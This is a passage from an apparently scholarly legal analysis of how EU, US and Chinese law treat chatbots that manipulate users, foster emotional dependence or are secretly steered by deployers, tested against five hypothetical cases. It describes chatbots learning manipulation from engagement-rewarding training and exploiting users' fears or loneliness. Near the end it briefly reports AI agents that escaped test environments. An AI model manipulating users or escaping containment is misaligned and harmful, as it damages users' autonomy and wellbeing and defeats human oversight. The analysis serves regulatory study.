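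The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can access to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also stop a chatbot, by default, from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, unless safety requires it (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, but the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring.

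Roeingh describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message seems harmless, but over months the child may come to depend on the chatbot. The law would require providers to judge the pattern of messages, and Roeingh doubts that they can say in advance where attachment becomes dependence. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, although training can produce the warm, agreeable manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. A provider might comply by removing a visible feature, such as a relationship score, without changing the chatbot's manner.

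The limit on memory is the most concrete duty in the proposal and the easiest to check. It is also the only rule on dependence discussed here that directly restricts the use of personal data. But a chatbot that has not kept a child's disclosure of suicidal thoughts from the night before may miss warning signs the next day. The safety exception only partly solves this problem, because a chatbot has to keep a good deal of data to identify which memories are necessary for safety.

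California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. Every operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexual content and send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill would have barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision.

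New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to users of any age. It defines a companion partly by its use of personal data. Such a system remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and must tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

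China has the most direct rule on dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft forbade providers to design services to create dependence or replace human company. It also forbade them to obstruct users who want to leave, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. However, providers had to assess users' emotions and reliance on the service to find out who was becoming dependent, which gives companies a reason to profile the people they are supposed to protect. The draft also banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the protection against dependence comes with state control over what a chatbot may tell its users.

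| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Main duty on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA, Article 17 | Proposal | Consumers, with an off switch for adults | Let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal | Minors | Avoid designs likely to create dependence, and by default do not reuse earlier conversations |
| California SB 243 | In force | All users, with more protection for known minors | Send known minors a reminder every three hours |
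| New York companion law | In force | All users | Remind users every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| China's measures on human-like AI | In force | All users, with more protection for minors | Do not design for dependence or obstruct users who want to leave |

The two American laws mostly cover disclosure and emergencies. Their reminders correct the belief that the chatbot is a person, but the user in Case B already knows it is a machine and thinks it understands her anyway. A three-hour interval between reminders also misses someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes every evening, and the disclosure experiments described earlier give little reason to expect a notice to have much effect. The laws' procedures for suicidal users may well save lives, but they begin at a crisis and do little about the months before it.

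### The five cases

These rules fit Case B best. Under the DFA, the user's continued conversation would be a transactional decision, the companion's pleas at goodbye might be a manipulative interface or even a blacklisted practice, and she could switch off the relationship features. China's measures would apply more directly to a similar service there, because the developer trained the chatbot to prolong conversations. If the user were 15, the KIDS Act would also stop the companion from bringing up last week's loneliness. As an adult in New York or California today, she is entitled to much less, mainly an emergency procedure in both states and, in New York, a reminder that she is talking to software. Nobody would have to prove that her belief about her friends was false, or even that she held it. That makes the rules easier to enforce, but they protect her belief only indirectly, by weakening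 the companion's influence over her.

In Case A, the DFA would strengthen a claim that the UCPD already supports. The woman's fear of losing her flat could count as a grave circumstance under Article 5(3), and a regulator could treat the assistant's appeals to that fear as manipulative under Article 10. The missing ban on exploiting vulnerability in advertising would have been simpler, because it would have prohibited the method without any argument about interfaces. The companion laws do not help her because they do not cover shopping assistants.

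Case C shows how much the DFA depends on commerce. Its Articles 10 and 12, like the UCPD, could cover only the hidden payment, not the attack on the candidate. Article 25 of the DSA is not limited to commerce and would apply well if the assistant were a platform. If the assistant were part of a designated social network or search engine, the Commission could ask whether the company had assessed the risk to elections.

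The rules barely apply to Case D. The assistant's one-sided answer about crime does not obstruct a choice on the screen, prolong the conversation or simulate friendship. Even if "interface" is read broadly, a selective account of a candidate is information about the world and does not function as a control. The one exception would arise if the man were 17 and had asked about crime in earlier conversations. The KIDS Act's limit on memory would then by default keep those questions out of the answer, and the assistant would have less reason to dwell on crime.

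The same limit could hinder the help in Case E. An assistant without a record of a 17-year-old's distrust of drug companies might recommend the trials he would dismiss. The assistant's provider could argue that a risk of stroke falls under the safety exception, and would probably be right, but a cautious company might find it easier to switch memory off for every minor. Neither the European proposals nor the American companion laws would restrict the assistant's argument about the garlic to the adult in Case E.

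## Material distortion and significant harm in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. It does not require a purchase, an interface or any use of personal data, so a chatbot that talks a man into hurting himself can violate it without selling him anything. But the ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which excludes most cases where only a person's beliefs change.

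To use Article 5(1)(a) against a chatbot, a regulator has to establish that:

1. a company placed the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it
2. the system deployed subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
3. those techniques had the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
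4. the distorted behaviour caused someone significant harm, or was reasonably likely to

The European Commission explains these elements most fully in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts (paragraph 5). Under paragraph 57, regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines. Paragraph 61 also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition.

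### How Parliament widened the first draft

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, covered only subliminal techniques, so it would have applied to almost nothing a chatbot does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Parliament made most of the later additions.

| | Commission draft, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
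| Purpose | The company uses the technique in order to distort behaviour | Distorting behaviour is the objective or merely the effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, including financial harm |
| Who suffers it | The person or another person | The person, another person or a group |
| Vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |

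Legislators also made one part of the test stricter. The 2021 draft required harm but set no minimum size. The wording under discussion by April 2023, reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), required significant harm and an appreciably impaired decision.

Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would also have protected people from AI systems that exploit their known or predicted personality traits. This would have covered a chatbot that infers that a man is fearful and exploits his fear, but the final Act omits this protection.

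### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness. The European Commission gives examples in paragraph 65, such as images flashed too quickly to notice and messages hidden under other sounds. A text-only chatbot can use few such techniques, since its user can read every word.

Paragraph 65 goes further than these examples. It covers influence on a person who is unaware of how the influence works or of its effects on her "value- and opinion-formation". One of its examples is misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that the person does not notice the rest. Taken literally, this would include any assistant that chooses which facts to mention. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the opinion criterion highly subjective and expects it to be difficult to apply. A narrower reading seems better, because the Act refers to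 techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", and someone who reads a one-sided answer is conscious of the answer, even if she does not notice what it omits. The remark about opinions also concerns only what makes a technique subliminal, so a regulator would still have to show distorted behaviour and harm.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are the ones a persuasive chatbot is most likely to use. Paragraph 67 describes them as techniques designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. An example in paragraph 68 is a system that uses someone's personal data to create highly persuasive messages and influences her choices to the point of significant harm. A technique counts even if the user notices it, as long as she can't resist it, so the ban avoids the difficulty with philosophical accounts that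 require manipulation to be hidden.

The European Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring that a person intended the manipulation. In paragraph 69 it explains that a system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earns good ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. The ban can then apply even though no human wanted the result. It does not apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A developer that rewards long conversations and never checks how its chatbot achieves them would be in a weak position, while one that tested for manipulation and corrected it would probably be safe. The Commission's reading stretches the word "purposefully", and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

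Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The ban can again apply without human intent, but under paragraph 73 a system that hallucinates incidentally may fall outside it if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys the system for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. General assistants answer questions about all of these every day. It is unclear whether this counts as deployment in a sensitive context, and so whether their providers can rely on paragraph 73.

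### Objective, effect and material distortion

The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or, under paragraph 82, the system itself. No such objective is needed if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour. Paragraph 84 gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If it exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is a likely result, the ban applies even though the provider meant well, and the regulator can act before anyone has a heart attack.

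The phrase "material distortion" comes from the UCPD, and in paragraph 80 the European Commission recommends consumer law as a guide to its meaning. The AI Act drops the link to a transaction, so the distorted decision can be about anything. The Commission also addresses how to judge a message written for one person, which the UCPD leaves open. The Commission says regulators should normally consider the average individual in the targeted group. If personalised manipulation makes that perspective difficult to apply or ineffective, paragraph 81 allows them to consider the effect on a specific individual.

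According to paragraph 79, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Few chatbot users could describe those effects, so on a literal reading hardly any decision made with a chatbot's help would be informed. The Act's own test, whether the technique impaired the person's ability to decide, is more manageable. It means comparing her decision with the one she would have made without the technique.

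Experiments can help with that comparison. In the e-book study, far more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot had hidden instructions to promote it than when they used an ordinary search page, so many of them would otherwise have chosen differently. Distortion would be harder to prove in political persuasion, because much of the effect seems to come from facts, and manipulative cues made little difference on policy questions in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment. A regulator might find appeals to fear throughout a company's transcripts and still be unable to show that the fear, rather than the accompanying arguments, changed anybody's decision.

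### What counts as significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm. In paragraphs 86 to 89 of its guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission groups the main kinds as physical, psychological, and financial or economic. Its example of psychological harm is a companion app that uses emotional cues to influence users' "feelings, dispositions, and opinions", makes them dependent and potentially leads to suicidal behaviour. The harm in this example is the dependence and what follows from it, rather than the change in opinions.

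Paragraph 92 lists factors for judging whether a harm is significant:

- its severity
- its context, including the combined effect of many actions
- its scale and intensity, including how many people it affects
- the vulnerability of the people affected
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

The cumulative factor matters for chatbots because a companion chatbot may do little damage in any one conversation. The scale factor is less useful because paragraph 91 requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in every case. It is doubtful that the ban would apply to a chatbot that cheated a million people out of five euros each.

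This ban does not cover harmless manipulation. In paragraph 134, the European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the long-term benefit outweighs it, so there is no significant harm. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them will find this example hard to accept.

Companies can also base a defence on the causal link. Under paragraph 94, a regulator considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. Paragraph 95 recommends transparency and user controls, compliance with other relevant laws, and good industry practice. Paragraph 96 excludes harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's life that the company doesn't know about and that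 make the user depressed. Article 5(1)(a) contains no defence based on precautions. The Commission derives one from the words "reasonably likely", which makes the ban work more like a duty of care.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion. Under paragraph 128, persuasion is transparent, supplies relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. According to paragraph 129, a system is persuading if it infers customers' feelings with their knowledge in order to support them, but manipulating if it secretly infers their feelings in order to offer them a higher price at a weak moment.

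Paragraph 129 is less convincing where it describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both parties, which is untrue of much honest selling and nearly all election campaigning. Transparency and accuracy are more useful tests, and easier to apply.

Paragraph 131 treats compliance with other laws, including the GDPR, as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. This could make the ban depend on the rules it is meant to supplement. A deployer that obtained valid consent to personalised suggestions could cite that consent as evidence that its sales pitch was not manipulative. However, under paragraph 131 compliant practices are only "more likely" to be lawful, so a regulator could still examine the pitch itself.

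### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or particular social or economic circumstances. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains in paragraph 113 that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. Paragraph 115 recommends precaution when the effects are uncertain, since a risk that is acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for a child.

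Under paragraph 109, a social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority. Temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may also count. Loneliness and grievances do not, because anybody can experience them, though exploiting them may still breach Article 5(1)(a). The man's fear of crime in cases C and D would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

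Two of the Commission's examples involve changes to users' beliefs, but neither treats the new belief as the harm. In paragraph 112, a chatbot detects discontent among migrants who use it and pushes them towards extremist views, including violence against other people. In paragraph 116, systems designed to keep children dependent may help to shape their values and beliefs, but the harm is physical and psychological damage to the child's development. The proposed KIDS Act would go further for minors by restricting designs likely to create emotional dependence.

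### The five cases

Case A is the most likely to succeed. The deployer secretly instructed the assistant to sell loans, and the assistant used information about the woman's fears to do so. The European Commission describes a very similar case in paragraph 82, where a chatbot uses advertisements that exploit people's specific vulnerabilities to push them into significantly harmful financial decisions. The assistant aimed to change her decision, and comparing its sales with those of a neutral version could show that it tends to do so.

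Harm is the weak point in Case A. A loan that costs a few hundred euros more than a good one may not cause significant harm, but one that leads to default and eviction surely does. The assistant had information that her card was overdue and that she feared losing her flat, so the company could hardly call that outcome unforeseeable. Article 5(1)(b) would be an alternative if she counted as over-indebted, but one overdue card is probably not enough. Under paragraph 125, that provision takes priority only if the assistant was aimed at her vulnerable group.

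Case B meets the first elements fairly easily. Nobody intended the companion to exploit its user's loneliness, but its developer rewarded long conversations, and paragraph 69 covers manipulation that a system learns in training. The user's behaviour has also changed, since she talks to the companion for longer and sees less of her friends. The case would most likely fail on harm. In paragraph 134 the European Commission accepts a humanlike and engaging companion as long as it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Her lawyers would need evidence of dependence or declining mental health, such as medical records. The company would blame the loneliness she already had, but paragraph 96 excuses only causes that were unknown and beyond the interactions with the system, and she had told the companion that she was lonely and it used what she said.

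In Case C, the assistant uses deceptive techniques. It makes false claims, and the deployer hides the sponsor who paid for them. If the man votes differently as a result, he has taken a decision he would not otherwise have taken. But he has lost no money and his health is unaffected, so the harm requirement is not met unless a changed vote is itself harmful. The article also covers harm to another person. If the false claims provoked someone to attack the candidate, the ban could apply, but losing an election is not obviously the kind of harm the Commission describes.

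Case D does not meet the technique requirement, because nobody paid for the answer and every statement in it is accurate. A regulator might argue that leaving out the candidate's other policies is misdirection under paragraph 65, or that the system learned to exploit his fear as described in paragraph 69. Even if one of these arguments succeeded, Case D would have the same problem with harm as Case C, and it lacks the lies that make Case C look serious.

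The assistant in Case E also uses no prohibited technique, because it fairly describes the risk of stroke and the trials. This is lawful persuasion, even though it draws on a painful fact about the user's father. If the assistant had exaggerated the danger to frighten him into taking the tablets, that might have been a deceptive technique that changed his behaviour. But the ban still would not apply if this left him healthier and caused no other serious harm.

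The claim would be much stronger if Case E were reversed, so that an assistant convinced the man that garlic could replace his tablets and he stopped taking them. The likely harm would be a stroke. The European Commission's allowance for hallucinations is weak on health matters, so the provider would need to show real safeguards. The false belief matters because the man acted on it and his action was dangerous. The AI Act reaches further than consumer law here because the regulator need not identify any decision about a product.

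### Can a changed vote or opinion count?

A vote can be "behaviour" even on a narrow reading of the Act, since voting is something people do and choosing a candidate is a decision. It is harder to say whether an opinion alone counts. The European Commission writes in paragraph 78 that material distortion can involve hindering free choice "including in relation to opinion- and belief-formation". But the article requires a distortion of behaviour and a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Paragraph 78 fits this wording if it is read as describing how a system impairs a decision by first changing what somebody believes. That reading seems right, given the instruction to interpret the ban narrowly.

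The same reasoning applies to lost trust. A woman who comes to distrust her doctor has changed her attitude, but her behaviour changes only if she acts on it, for example by cancelling an operation. The effect on her health may then be significant harm. Distrust of election officials might also change her behaviour by leading her to stay at home on polling day, but the harm would be just as hard to establish as in Case C.

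The wider reading of "significant harm" has some support. Recital 29, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, introduces health and financial interests with "in particular", so the list may not be complete. The article covers harm to groups, and an electorate is a group. The European Commission accepts in paragraph 86 that individual harms may combine with wider harm to society, and in paragraph 73 it lists elections among the contexts where serious harmful consequences are likely. On this reading, deceiving voters on a large scale could be significant harm even if no voter loses money or becomes ill.

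The narrower reading relies on paragraph 91, which defines significant harm by its effects on health and economic interests and insists on material effects on individuals. Harm to society can add to those effects but does not seem to replace them. When the Commission discusses polarisation in paragraph 120, its example leads to possible violence, injuries and deaths. The structure of the Act points the same way. Annex III classifies AI systems intended to influence people's votes as high-risk, which permits them subject to safeguards, and those safeguards will not apply until December 2027. (This argument is not decisive, since the annex also covers honest campaigning, and paragraph 37 allows for a high-risk system to breach Article 5 as well.)

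A court would probably adopt the narrower reading for a single voter. A better test of that reading would be a hidden campaign of lies that reversed a close election, because the effect on each voter might be one changed vote while the overall harm would be enormous.

### Is the ban too narrow?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban has a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. Some legal scholars go further and argue that the Act leaves large gaps in protection against covert AI persuasion. The most basic objection is that manipulation wrongs people by interfering with their reasoning, regardless of the consequences. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act covers outcome harm but not most process harm. A practical objection is that dependence and changed convictions develop slowly, over many conversations that each look trivial, so a regulator that needs evidence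 of significant harm may have to act late.

The usual objection to a wider ban is that it would cover ordinary advertising and speech. Perfume adverts exploit insecurity, charities' photographs of hungry children work on guilt, and politicians appeal to fear. Without Article 5(1)(a)'s harm requirement, any of these might be illegal if an AI system produced them. Recital 29 is meant to prevent this. Under the text reproduced on the page *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation. A wider ban might also lead companies to make their assistants avoid elections, religion and medicine for fear of the Act's largest fines, and people in Case E's position would lose good advice.

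This is a good reason not to delete the harm requirement alone. It is a weaker objection to a rule that depends on something easier to identify than manipulation, such as a concealed payment. People can recognise a perfume advert as an advert, but the man in Case C does not know that anyone paid for his answer.

Legislators have already banned some AI practices without requiring proof of significant harm. In July 2026 they added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. These bans apply to providers whose systems are meant to produce such material, or foreseeably produce it without adequate safeguards. The approach works because a regulator can usually tell from an image whether it breaks the rule. Manipulation is harder to recognise in text, because the same appeal to fear may fairly warn one reader and exploit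 another.

### Disclosure and the code of practice

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act began to apply in August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on these duties.

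The European Commission expects such labels to reduce harmful effects on people's opinions and beliefs (paragraph 71). They would do little in the five cases, because the users already know they are talking to a machine. Article 50 does not require a company to reveal a sponsor, its instructions to the model or the personal data behind an answer. A further duty covers systems that recognise emotions, but the Act defines these as systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. A chatbot that infers fear from typed messages therefore need not disclose this, unlike a voice assistant that detects fear in a caller's tone.

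The Commission accepts in a footnote to paragraph 72 that deceptive techniques may still distort behaviour despite a disclosure notice, and that the ban may then apply if its other conditions are met. In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels barely changed what people chose, which suggests that notices will often fail to prevent such distortion.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, deals with belief more directly. It helps developers comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind most chatbots. One chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess. One of these is harmful manipulation, which the code defines partly as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The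 definition mentions conversations with many exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It does not require a particular person to have suffered significant harm.

Developers that follow the code must decide in advance what level of this risk is acceptable, test their models for it, reduce it if it is too high, and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, which measured how far Gemini changed beliefs and choices, is an example of how such a test could work. Testing models also makes sense because training seems to affect persuasiveness far more than personal data does.

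The code still offers individuals little protection. It concerns manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so changing one woman's view of her friends would not qualify unless the model did the same to many people. A developer can also test its model thoroughly and still have no control over the deployer in Case A, who later tells the model to sell loans. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the Act still requires companies that do not sign to assess and reduce serious risks by other means.

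### Who enforces the ban

Companies that breach Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 4% of turnover under the GDPR. When the European Commission wrote its guidelines, enforcement was mainly the responsibility of national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe. According to paragraph 53 of the guidelines, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain.

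The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed who enforces the ban but left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) untouched. It is already in force and is separate from the proposed Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. Under its new version of Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office is therefore responsible for ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. If the deployer in Case A built its shopping assistant on another company's model, a national authority would usually handle the case.

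This division helps in cases like B, where the evidence lies in how a company trained its model. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep documents, and it can inspect the company's premises. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of fining it, much as Italy's AGCM did in its chatbot cases.

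The power to fine expires after five years, counted from the end of the infringement if it is continuous. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. That would help in cases involving companion chatbots, whose effects may take a long time to appear.

No authority appears to have brought a public case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission announced on 30 July 2026 that enforcement of the prohibitions was starting. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, but they concerned the rules on general-purpose models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first formal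 cases are also expected under those rules. These cases follow incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and reached outside organisations, and do not concern persuasion.

The lack of cases is unsurprising, because many member states set up their authorities late and the AI Office has had its present powers only since the summer. A regulator that finds a manipulative chatbot may also have an easier time using the UCPD or the GDPR's fairness principle, neither of which requires significant harm. The AI Act's ban is most useful when those laws do not apply and the harm is serious, for example when a free chatbot with nothing to sell persuades someone to stop taking their medicine.

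## Deception and unfairness in US enforcement

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Federal regulators rely mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC enforces it, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. AI products are not exempt. But these laws protect people as consumers, so they rarely help when the only effect on someone is a change in what they believe.

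### What the FTC has to prove

Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and the FTC needs only one of them.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The company's motive does not matter. *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Noah Phillips's 2019 ruling for the FTC against Cambridge Analytica, describes a material statement as one likely to affect consumers' "choice of, or conduct regarding a product". This definition is a little broader than the EU's "transactional decision" test, because using a free product is clearly conduct regarding it.

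The FTC presumes that an express claim is material. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) explains that, unless an implied claim is reasonably clear, the FTC needs evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understood the company to be making it. The FTC generally does not challenge opinions that a company states correctly, because they are neither true nor false.

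A practice can be unfair without a false statement if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In principle, this could cover an accurate but manipulative sales pitch. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional effects do not ordinarily count. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, but the European Commission's reading of the AI Act does not allow harm to be added up in this way.

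A changed opinion rarely meets the FTC's test for deception or for unfairness. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a man that a candidate wants to close every police station, and he believes it. The lie is not material in the FTC's sense because he has made no choice about a product. The practice is also hard to call unfair, because he has lost no money and the company would argue that he could have checked the claim. The FTC can't base a finding of unfairness mainly on harm to democracy, because Congress decided in 1994 that public policy may not be the primary basis for such a finding.

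### Cambridge Analytica

The FTC's best-known case about personal data and political persuasion was a case about a lie on a consent screen.

Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell voter profiling to American campaigns. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the pages people "liked" on Facebook could predict their personality traits. In 2014 the company began working with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, whose app paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and asked for access to their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first to give access. The app then displayed a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", but it still collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads directly to that person's profile.

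Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans gave the app access. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on their friends, another 50 to 65 million people. Kogan calculated personality scores from this data, and the partners matched the scores to voter records.

Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt by the time the FTC brought its complaint in July 2019, and it did not defend itself. The Commission found that the promise was false and that many people would probably have refused without it. It also found that the company had made false claims about following a data transfer agreement between the EU and the United States. The complaint did not charge unfairness, and the Commission did not consider whether the political messages had worked or whether profiling voters' personalities to influence them was wrong.

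The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica prohibits misleading statements about what data the company collects and why, and requires it to delete the data it took, but does not forbid voter profiling. The main charge covered only the people who had used the app. It did not cover their friends, who were about 200 times as numerous, because nobody had asked them for anything or made false statements to them. If the app had honestly explained its purpose, the FTC would have had no deception case about the survey.

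Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled with the FTC and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order about its users' privacy. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so the earlier order made such a large penalty possible.

### The FTC's guidance on steering and its AI cases

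*The Luring Test*, an FTC blog post for businesses from May 2023, came close to the subject of belief. In it, FTC lawyer Michael Atleson warned that companies would use generative AI "to better persuade people and change their behavior", and that the agency had authority over such conduct when it was commercial. He wrote that companies could break the law by steering people into harmful decisions about matters such as money, health or housing, and that people should know if a chatbot is directing them to a product because of a commercial relationship. Case A involves such a relationship, since its shopping assistant earns a commission on the loans it recommends.

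The post no longer seems to represent the agency's position. According to the news site Common Dreams, the FTC under its present chairman, Andrew Ferguson, removed four years of business guidance posts from its website in 2025, including material on AI. The post was never legally binding, and section 5 has not changed, so the FTC could still bring the case that Atleson described.

Its actual cases have mostly been about what companies said when they were selling something.

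| Company | Practice alleged | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Advertising a "robot lawyer" without evidence that it could do a lawyer's work | Deception | Order, January 2025 |
| Workado | Overstating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text | Deception | Order, August 2025 |
| Air AI | False promises about earnings and refunds | Deception | Settlement, March 2026, with a ban on marketing business opportunities |
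| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Falsely claiming to target adverts using conversations that smart devices had overheard | Deception | Settlements totalling $930,000, May 2026 |
| OkCupid and Match | Sharing users' photos and locations with another company, against the privacy policy | Deception | Agreed order lasting 10 years |
| Rytr | Selling an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews | Unfairness, and supplying others with the means to deceive | Order in December 2024, set aside in December 2025 |

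Air AI sold to entrepreneurs and small businesses, and the FTC's charges against it included false earnings claims, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the case against the dating site OkCupid, which resembles the Cambridge Analytica case on a smaller scale because the FTC objected to a broken promise. In the Cox Media case, according to the news site Record of Record, the firms said that they could target adverts using people's private conversations and that those people had agreed to it, and the FTC alleged that both claims were false.

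Rytr is the most relevant case here because the FTC had treated supplying a text generator as unfair in itself. Ferguson dissented as a commissioner. After he became chairman, the FTC withdrew the order on the ground that the complaint had never described a violation of section 5, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. An unfairness case about what a chatbot writes, rather than what its maker advertises, therefore looks unlikely for now. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) predicts that the agency will tie remedies to actual consumer harm and leave the larger questions about AI to Congress.

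### Companion chatbots at the FTC

In January 2025 the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika. Their 67-page complaint (Mills 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*) alleged that Replika's maker advertised unproven mental health benefits and designed the chatbot to make users emotionally dependent. The allegation about advertising fits the FTC's usual approach. The allegation about dependence is closer to Case B, in which a companion chatbot exploits a woman's loneliness, and could probably succeed only as an unfairness claim. The FTC does not appear to have acted on the complaint.

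In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers advertising, safety and data handling, as well as how the companies make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The study had no specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for research into how companions affect the social relationships and mental health of children and teenagers, so the study could produce some of the missing evidence on Case B, at least for young users.

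The report had not appeared by June 2026. Ferguson suggested then that it would inform the FTC's enforcement strategy but that the agency would begin cautiously (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

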